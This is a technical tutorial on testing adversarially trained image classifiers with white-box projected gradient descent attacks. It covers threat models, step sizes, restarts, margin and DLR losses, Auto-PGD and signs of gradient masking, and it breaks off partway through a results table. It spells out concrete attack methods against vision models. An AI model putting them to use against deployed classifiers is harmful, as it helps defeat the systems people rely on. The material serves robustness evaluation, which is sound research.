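# Testing adversarially trained defences with white-box projected gradient descent attacks they were not trained on

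## Why a defence is tested with an attack it was not trained on

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class, then outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

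The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack against the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer on the resulting adversarial examples. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) still describes this as a state-of-the-art defence. But if the finished model resists the training attack, few adversarial examples may remain, or the attack may have stopped finding them. Telling these cases apart takes a test attack that searches harder than the training attack, or differently.

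### What the attacker may change and know

A test needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The attacker usually aims to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), but sometimes aims for a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

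The perturbation set $S$ contains every change the attacker may make. For images, it usually consists of all changes whose size is at most a limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon). The size depends on the norm, which is the rule for combining the changes to individual pixels. For example, in a greyscale image of four pixels, each with a value between 0 for black and 1 for white, one attacker might shift all four pixels by 0.03, while another shifts only one pixel, by 0.06.

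| Norm | How to compute it | Four pixels by 0.03 | One pixel by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest change to any pixel | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| L2 | square root of the summed squares | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.12 | 0.06 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows a change of 0.05 to every pixel but forbids a change of 0.1 to a single pixel, while an L1 limit of 0.1 does the reverse. Papers also give the limit, epsilon, on different scales. An epsilon of 8 on the 0–255 scale of stored images is about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale.

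Epsilon, the limit on the attacker's changes, has to be small enough that an image's correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right. Below 0.5, the choice of epsilon is a convention. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

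The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and knows how the defence works. A black-box attacker can only send queries, or has only limited information such as the training data. Tests of defences normally assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. White-box tests are also more useful because a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, and the converse does not hold.

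A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy under a given attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack has altered them. It estimates the model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which no change from the set $S$ produces a wrong answer.

### What adversarial training optimises

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

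$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change to the image and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part searches the set $S$ of allowed changes for the one that most increases the loss on each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. A model whose worst-case loss was near zero would be robust to every attack within $S$, whatever its design.

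Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, since the loss rises and falls irregularly across the set. The training attack supplies an approximation. The cheapest one in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

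The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small shift raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full epsilon in that direction in a single step.

For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the strongest perturbation within the epsilon limit exactly. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels with weights $w_i$, a shift of at most epsilon in pixel $i$ can change the score by at most $\epsilon|w_i|$. Shifting each pixel by epsilon according to the sign of its weight reaches that maximum for every pixel. The total change, $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel moves by more than epsilon. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples at an epsilon of 0.25.

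A deep network is approximately linear only near the starting image $x$. The gradient may be different at a distance of epsilon, so a single full-size step can reach a loss well below the maximum. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and projects back into the perturbation set after each, follows changes in the gradient better, though it can also stop at a local maximum.

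The approximation matters because the outer minimisation acts only on the points that the attack returns. Training can lower the loss at those points either by making the model robust or by bending the loss surface near the training images so that the attack steps towards harmless points. The training loss looks equally good either way. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients don't lead to adversarial examples even though such examples exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described such models as lacking useful gradients, and showed that an attacker can recover the harmful directions by other means, such as using a substitute model.

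Mądry and colleagues gave a standard example using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a wide network on FGSM examples at an epsilon of 8 on the 0–255 scale. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples but 0.0% of PGD examples made from the same images with the same epsilon. They attributed this to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

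### Why a measured accuracy can only be too high

That collapse was extreme, but the direction of the error is always the same, and a short argument shows why. For test image $i$, let $r_i = 1$ if the model answers correctly for every change in $S$, and 0 otherwise. An attack $A$ returns one change from $S$ for this image. Let $a_i = 1$ if the model still answers correctly after that change, and 0 otherwise. Whenever $r_i = 1$, the model is right for all allowed changes, including the one the attack returned, so $a_i = 1$ as well. Hence $r_i \le a_i$ for every image, and averaging over the $N$ test images gives

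$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i}_{\text{accuracy under attack } A}$$

The accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger search turns some of the $a_i$ from 1 to 0, which lowers the measured accuracy towards the true one. The bound holds for any attack whose changes lie in $S$. If a programming error lets the changes fall outside $S$, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

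*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the loss under an attack with the loss on an ordinary held-out test set. The held-out loss is an unbiased estimate, too high on some samples and too low on others, whereas the loss under a particular attack is biased towards making the model look good. More test images reduce the chance variation, but only a better attack reduces the bias.

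The bound also helps identify results that cannot be right. An attack is always allowed to leave the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained network above had a clean accuracy of 90.3% and an accuracy of 95.1% under FGSM. The attack was correcting some of the model's mistakes, which was reason enough to distrust the result before anyone ran PGD. Many evaluators now attack only the images that the model already classifies correctly, which hides this problem because the measured accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy.

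Different attacks on one model produce different upper bounds, and the lowest is the most informative. Mądry and colleagues also trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD, again with an L-infinity limit of 8, and reported these accuracies:

| Test attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, examples made on a copy trained without adversarial examples | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, examples made on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
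| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box (the training attack) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Every row is a valid bound on the same model's robustness to the same perturbation set. A reader who saw only the second row would think the defence nearly perfect. The training attack gave a much tighter bound but still overstated the robustness by at least 4.2 points. Running the attack for thirteen more steps was enough to reveal this gap.

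Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly, one attack fools it on 30 of them and another on 25, with 10 images in common. Separately, the attacks give bounds of 70% and 75%. Together they fool the model on 45 images, so the bound falls to 55%. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an image succeeds. Carlini and Wagner described this approach as sound but substantially harder, and it remains impractical for most large networks.

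Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust PGD as a test when the defence was trained on it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies on gradients alone. Carlini and colleagues warned that testing with the training attack is dangerous even when people regard it as the strongest one known, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a defence tuned to resist it. More recent evidence favours PGD as a baseline, at least for publicly ranked models. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy given by a combination of attacks that takes much more computation. This result describes typical models, so it may not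 hold for a new defence.

Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that applies while the prediction is still correct. An evaluator can turn the results into an accuracy by counting the images for which the smallest change found is larger than epsilon. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) points out that one run therefore covers every epsilon, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. As before, a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is, because the changes it finds are larger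 than necessary.

### Three ways the test attack can differ

In the first kind of mismatch, the training and test attacks differ only in how well they search for adversarial examples. Training uses FGSM, or PGD with few steps, and the test uses PGD with many steps over the same perturbation set. If accuracy falls, the developer's claim fails, because each new adversarial example is within the limits the developer specified. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

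A training attack can also search the right set of changes but target the wrong model. Some defences contain a step that blocks gradients, such as a rounding operation or a program that cleans the image before classification. If the attack replaces that step with a smooth approximation, or leaves it out, it finds changes that damage the simplified model but may do little to the real one. Running the attack for more iterations does not fix this, because even the best possible change against the simplified model may not fool the full defence. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to examples transferred from another model, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

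PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images before classification, does not rely on adversarial training, but it shows how far measured accuracy can fall under a new attack. In its original evaluation it kept about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10% with an attack that needs no gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% by running the real cleaning step when computing the model's answer and using an approximation only for the gradient. When they used the approximation for both, the attack failed completely. A drop in accuracy refutes the defence's claim even if the search is weak or the gradient is approximate, because the images are within the stated limits and the full defence misclassifies them.

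The third possibility is a test over a different perturbation set: another norm, a larger epsilon, or a change such as rotation that no norm limit describes well. A drop in accuracy is then weaker evidence against the defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose developers claim robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5. They say that adversarial examples with an L-infinity size below 0.1 are worth knowing about, but that their existence "is not a break of the defense", since the developers never claimed robustness to them. Such a result shows a limit of the defence, and refutes the developers' claim only if they claimed robustness in general.

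A successful adversarial example refutes a robustness claim if the size of its change, measured in the claim's norm, is within the claimed limit, whichever attack produced it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting all of them by 0.1 gives an L2 size of about 5.5, far outside a limit of 1.5. Shifting only 200 of them by 0.1 gives about 1.4, so an adversarial example of that kind would refute the L2 claim even if it came from an L-infinity attack.

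The upper-bound argument applies separately to each new perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on L-infinity PGD and then attacked it with PGD under the L2 norm. The attack found no adversarial examples even at an epsilon of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to alter the digit itself. A later attack that used only the model's answers, without gradients, showed that the classifier was significantly more brittle than the PGD results indicated.

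## How to run a projected gradient descent attack

Two evaluators can both report accuracy "under PGD" after running attacks of very different strength. Each has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts, and the loss to maximise. With a bad choice, the attack misses adversarial examples and the defence looks more robust than it is.

### The algorithm

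PGD attacks each image separately. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting change $\delta_0$ inside the perturbation set. For L-infinity, draw each pixel's change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For L2, draw a random direction and a length of at most $\epsilon$. Clip $x+\delta_0$ so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
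2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$. For L-infinity, $u = \delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. For L2, $u = \delta_t + \alpha\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$.
4. Project $u$ back into the perturbation set. For L-infinity, limit each entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For L2, if $\lVert u\rVert_2$ exceeds $\epsilon$, multiply $u$ by $\epsilon/\lVert u\rVert_2$.
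5. Clip $x+u$ to valid pixel values. The remaining change is $\delta_{t+1}$.
6. Classify $x+\delta_{t+1}$. Keep this point if its margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) is the lowest so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the attack has taken $k$ steps, then return the point it kept.

Both versions of step 3 use the step that raises the loss fastest among all small steps of a given size in the chosen norm. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (3, −4) and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The L-infinity step is (0.05, −0.05). The gradient has an L2 length of 5, so the L2 step is (0.03, −0.04). If the total change then came to (0.09, −0.12), its length would be 0.15, and projection onto an L2 limit of 0.1 would shrink it to (0.06, −0.08). Both versions discard the gradient's length, which makes the step size easier to choose, as Mądry and colleagues note.

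Clipping pixels to between 0 and 1 can't push a change beyond epsilon, because the original pixel is already in that range and clipping only moves the changed pixel back towards it. A more common mistake is to apply epsilon in the wrong units. Many models first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation, and the attack should treat these steps as part of the model. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an epsilon of 8/255 applied after the division allows a change of only 2/255 to the actual image.

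### A worked example with one input

Suppose the attacker can change a single number $d$ between −1 and 1, and the model's margin is

$$m(d) = 1 - 6d + 6d^2$$

The margin is negative for $d$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, so adversarial examples exist. The slope at $d=0$ is −6, so increasing $d$ lowers the margin at first. FGSM therefore takes the full step to $d=1$, where the margin is 1 again, the same as on the unmodified input. Someone testing with FGSM alone would count this input as robust.

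PGD with a step of 0.25 succeeds from both of the starting points below.

| Step | $d$, starting at 0 | Margin | $d$, starting at −0.6 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 6.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.35 | 3.835 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.65 | −0.365 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.44 |

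The first run lands on the minimum, where the slope is zero, and stays there. The second jumps over the minimum and keeps oscillating between 0.4 and 0.65. Both of those points fool the model, but only by luck. With a step of 0.5 from $d=-0.2$, the search alternates between 0.3, where the margin is −0.26, and 0.8, where it is 0.04. After twenty steps it is at 0.8. The algorithm keeps the best point because an attack that returned only its last point would miss the adversarial example it had found on the first step.

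A bad step size can make the attack fail even if it keeps the best point it finds. With a step of 0.7 from $d=-0.6$, the search alternates between 0.1 and 0.8 and never enters the region where the model is wrong, however many steps it takes. Twenty steps of 0.01 from $d=0$ reach only 0.2, where the margin is still 0.04, but more steps would reach that region.

### How many steps, and how long

A pixel that starts at $-\epsilon$ may need to end at $+\epsilon$, so the number of steps times $\alpha$ should be more than $2\epsilon$. When Mądry and colleagues tested their models at many values of $\epsilon$, they used 100 steps of $2.5\epsilon/100$, enough to reach the boundary from any start and still move along it. Their standard attack on handwritten digits took 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4, less than the 0.6 needed to go from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$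 is 0.3. The digit classifier's accuracy was 93.2% under this attack and 91.8% under one with 100 steps. The shorter reach may explain part of the difference. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of $0.25\epsilon$, a total of $5\epsilon$, with a random start and three restarts.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps and checking that the curve flattens. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds on any more images. For an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they say that white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that took a million. They also argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason to stop early. A run as short as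 three steps can also miss the sudden loss of robustness known as catastrophic overfitting.

A flat curve may also mean that the attack is stuck, as with the step of 0.7 in the worked example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small. Running many steps is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack. They ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts on dozens of published defences, changing only the step size. The table gives the remaining accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models at an epsilon of 8/255, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column shows results for their own method, Auto-PGD, which sets the step size automatically.

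| Defence | $\alpha=\epsilon/10$ | $\alpha=\epsilon/4$ | $\alpha=2\epsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |

Step size hardly matters for the PGD-trained model, but an evaluator who tried only small steps on the model trained with feature scattering would overstate its accuracy by about ten points. A step of $2\epsilon$ moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its allowed range, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search. When this step beats smaller ones, the defence has probably made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020)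 also warns that the best step size and the necessary number of steps differ substantially between defences.

Plotting the loss for a single image over the course of the attack also helps. Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step if the loss doesn't mostly move in the attacker's favour. The plot only helps check whether the search is working and doesn't measure the model's robustness. Durgule trained a small network on images of clothing against attacks of two different strengths and found that the resulting models had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracy.

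### A step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD begins with a step of $2\epsilon$ and shortens it when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, which is known as momentum. If $x_t$ is the current image and $z$ is the point an ordinary PGD step would reach, the next image is

$$x_{t+1} = P_S\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

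where $P_S$ stands for projection and clipping.

The algorithm tests whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, which can indicate that the search is cycling. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long first stage explores the whole set, and the later stages refine the most promising point.

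Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. Accuracy under Auto-PGD averaged 54.00% over all the models, against 54.84% for the most successful fixed setting. This gain is small, and the main benefit is protection against a badly chosen step size. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse resembled the feature-scattering model in the table, where steps of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

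### Random starts and restarts

Without a random start, PGD follows the same path every time and takes its first gradient at the clean image, where training may have distorted the loss surface. A random start avoids both problems, and running the attack from several starts gives it more chances to avoid a poor local maximum. Carlini and colleagues say that at least ten starting points have proved effective.

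Adding restarts and adding steps affect an attack differently. On the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, 40-step PGD left 93.2% accuracy with one start and 90.4% with twenty. Using 100 steps and twenty starts lowered it to 89.3%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives a more extreme comparison for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model whose measured accuracy was 57.4%. Taking 100 steps without restarts lowered this only to 57.2%, while an outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The evaluator used only 1,000 test images, for which chance variation is about 1.6 points in either direction, so restarts may not explain the whole gap.

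A thousand restarts of 100 steps require 100,000 gradient computations per image, and many of the runs fail in the same way. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises both purely random starting points and giving every image the same number of steps, since some images are misclassified after a few steps and others probably never will be. The paper proposes using the loss to estimate how hard each image is to attack and giving the hardest images lower priority, which finds more adversarial examples for a fixed amount of computation. An evaluator with enough compute to attack every surviving image thoroughly has less need of this method.

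### Which loss to increase

Most PGD attacks increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The model computes its probabilities from its scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. With two classes and a margin $m$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

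At a margin of 50, the fraction is about $2\times10^{-22}$. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect an L-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But in the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 differs from it by about $6\times10^{-8}$, so the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. The correct class's score contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1-p_y$, so its contribution becomes zero. At still larger margins the other contribution becomes zero too, and the attack has no direction to move in.

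Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, traced this failure in networks that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the two scores were 49.2 and −48.6, and the computed gradient was exactly zero. The networks had no defence, but ordinary training on an easy task had made them extremely confident. On one of them, accuracy under a cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as epsilon grew from 4/255 to 16/255. A proper search could not produce that rise, because the larger set of allowed changes contains the smaller one. An attack that used the scores directly reduced accuracy to 0% at both values of epsilon. Mahmood and colleagues add that a random start doesn't reliably help, because zero gradients can recur after the first step.

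Cross-entropy also doesn't directly measure whether the model misclassifies an input. Suppose that at one point the correct class has a probability of 0.3 and seven other classes have 0.1 each, so the model is right with a loss of 1.20. At another point the correct class has 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that kept the point with the highest cross-entropy would discard the adversarial example.

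The margin loss avoids both problems. It is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. It comes from Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven loss functions for their attack and found that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. They also compared three ways to keep pixel values valid, and found that this choice mattered less when the loss function was good.

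The margin loss still depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the loss 1,000 times larger. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, in which "logits" is another name for the scores:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the loss. The formula needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues, who had only two, used the numerator alone, which is the margin loss.

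The choice of loss can greatly change how effective an attack is. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that controls the network's level sets, the sets of inputs on which an output stays constant. All six versions of ordinary PGD left it with 78.94% accuracy when they used cross-entropy, and with between 40.21% and 42.30% when they used the margin loss. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before computing the loss made the cross-entropy attack far more effective, although it did not change the model's predictions.

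Across the 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on each model and found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy is still worth running. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps with the margin loss reduced it to 46.8%. Cross-entropy also gave the best results on models that make random choices when classifying, probably because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the prediction has changed.

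### Aiming for a particular wrong class

An untargeted attack can fail where a targeted one would succeed, even though it accepts any wrong answer. The untargeted margin loss focuses on whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. That class may come close to overtaking the correct one and then stop, while another class that started with a lower score would have succeeded. A targeted attack tries to raise the score of one chosen class throughout, and the evaluator repeats it for several classes. An image counts as robust only if all of these runs fail.

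Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD, using the DLR loss and five restarts, with a targeted version aimed at the nine wrong classes that had the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The feature-scattering model's accuracy was 48.96% under the untargeted attack and 37.29% under the targeted one. On the handwritten digits the untargeted version was usually stronger, so it makes sense to run both. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 untried on ImageNet.

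### Combining runs image by image

Different starts, losses and targets defeat different images, so the evaluator should combine results separately for each image and only then take the average. In the 100-image example above, two attacks that left 70% and 75% separately left 55% together. If $a_i^A$ is 1 when the model withstands attack $A$ on image $i$ and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{A}\; a_i^{A}$$

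Reporting the lowest of the separate averages would give 70% in that example. Combining results image by image can also save time, because the second attack only has to run on images on which the first failed.

Croce and Hein tested a model trained with bilateral adversarial training against AutoAttack, their standard combination of Auto-PGD and other attacks. Individually, the four attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. Together they reduced it to 29.35%, almost two points lower than the best single attack. The gain from combining attacks depends on how much they differ. Carlini and colleagues point out that running PGD alongside the Basic Iterative Method adds little, because the Basic Iterative Method is nearly the same algorithm without the random start.

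*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that a model that makes random choices will probably misclassify a clean image at least once if an evaluator classifies it often enough. If the model is right 99% of the time, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 37%. Counting any failure during a long attack as a successful attack would therefore make the defence look worse than it is, and the measured accuracy would no longer be a valid upper bound. Croce and Hein instead classified each finished adversarial example five times, chose the example that fooled the model most often, and reported the average accuracy over repeated classifications.

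### How close PGD comes to the best gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary because they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find significantly higher losses than PGD.

One experiment ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points per image, using five handwritten digits and five CIFAR-10 images, on both normally trained and adversarially trained networks. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set. The runs had therefore found many separate maxima with similar losses. Another run, or another gradient method, would probably reach a similar loss.

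The experiment has limits. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that gradient methods would rarely find them. If one start in 100,000 led to such a maximum, 100,000 starts would still miss it 37% of the time. The sample of ten images is also small. If the pattern failed for 1% of images, a sample that size would contain no such images about 90% of the time. Restarts can also matter even when losses are similar, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image near the boundary between classes is misclassified. Twenty restarts lowered the accuracy on their digits by almost three percentage points.

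A narrow cluster of final losses also doesn't prove that the search has reached the maximum loss. If the gradient is zero at every point the attack tries, every run stays where it started and all the final losses are close to zero. In the runs of Mądry and colleagues, the loss rose before it levelled off, which is better evidence than the clustering alone.

Later tests support the conjecture fairly well for the models it came from. On the CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured 44.56% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 44.04% under the full AutoAttack. On the digit classifier, an attack that uses no gradients lowered accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 89.40% for Auto-PGD. PGD had therefore missed some adversarial examples, though this doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that rely on gradients.

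The conjecture is based on observations of particular networks, not a proof, and it fails for others. On the level-set model, accuracy was 78.94% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss at every step size tried, but only about 40% under PGD with the margin loss. Both attacks use only gradients and search the same perturbation set.

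## How to tell a robust model from one that hides its gradients

When PGD fails to fool a model on an image, either the perturbation set contains no adversarial example, or it contains one and the search missed it by following the gradients elsewhere. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. With the level-set model, exposing the adversarial examples that PGD had missed required changing the loss.

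### How gradients become useless

A model can learn to mask its gradients during training. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction, starting from the image. On an undefended network, the loss climbed quickly and stayed high, while on a robust one it climbed much less. On networks that masked their gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell rapidly, so a full-size FGSM step could land beyond the peak, where the loss was low again.

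Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that comes from the defence's design, and they describe three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though a slightly larger change could alter the model's answer.

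Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as cropping the image differently each time. A gradient computed for one crop may be a poor guide to the next. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 over the random choices but has a standard deviation of 10. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single sample has the correct sign only 54% of the time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient of the whole process is a product with one factor per round, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an attack. Over 50 rounds, halving the gradient each time shrinks it to about $9\times10^{-16}$ of its original size, while doubling it each time multiplies it by about $10^{15}$.

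Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Gradient masking can also appear in models that were not meant to be defences, such as the ballot-reading networks of Mahmood and colleagues. On one network, the computed gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images of clearly blank or filled bubbles. On another, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and for none of the blank ones. A linear classifier trained on the same data had no zero gradients on these images.

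### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working properly. Gomes checked for four of them on CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the percentage of images that each of six models still classified correctly, at an epsilon of 8/255 unless the column gives another limit. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient of the loss from the model's outputs on randomly perturbed copies of the image.

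| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
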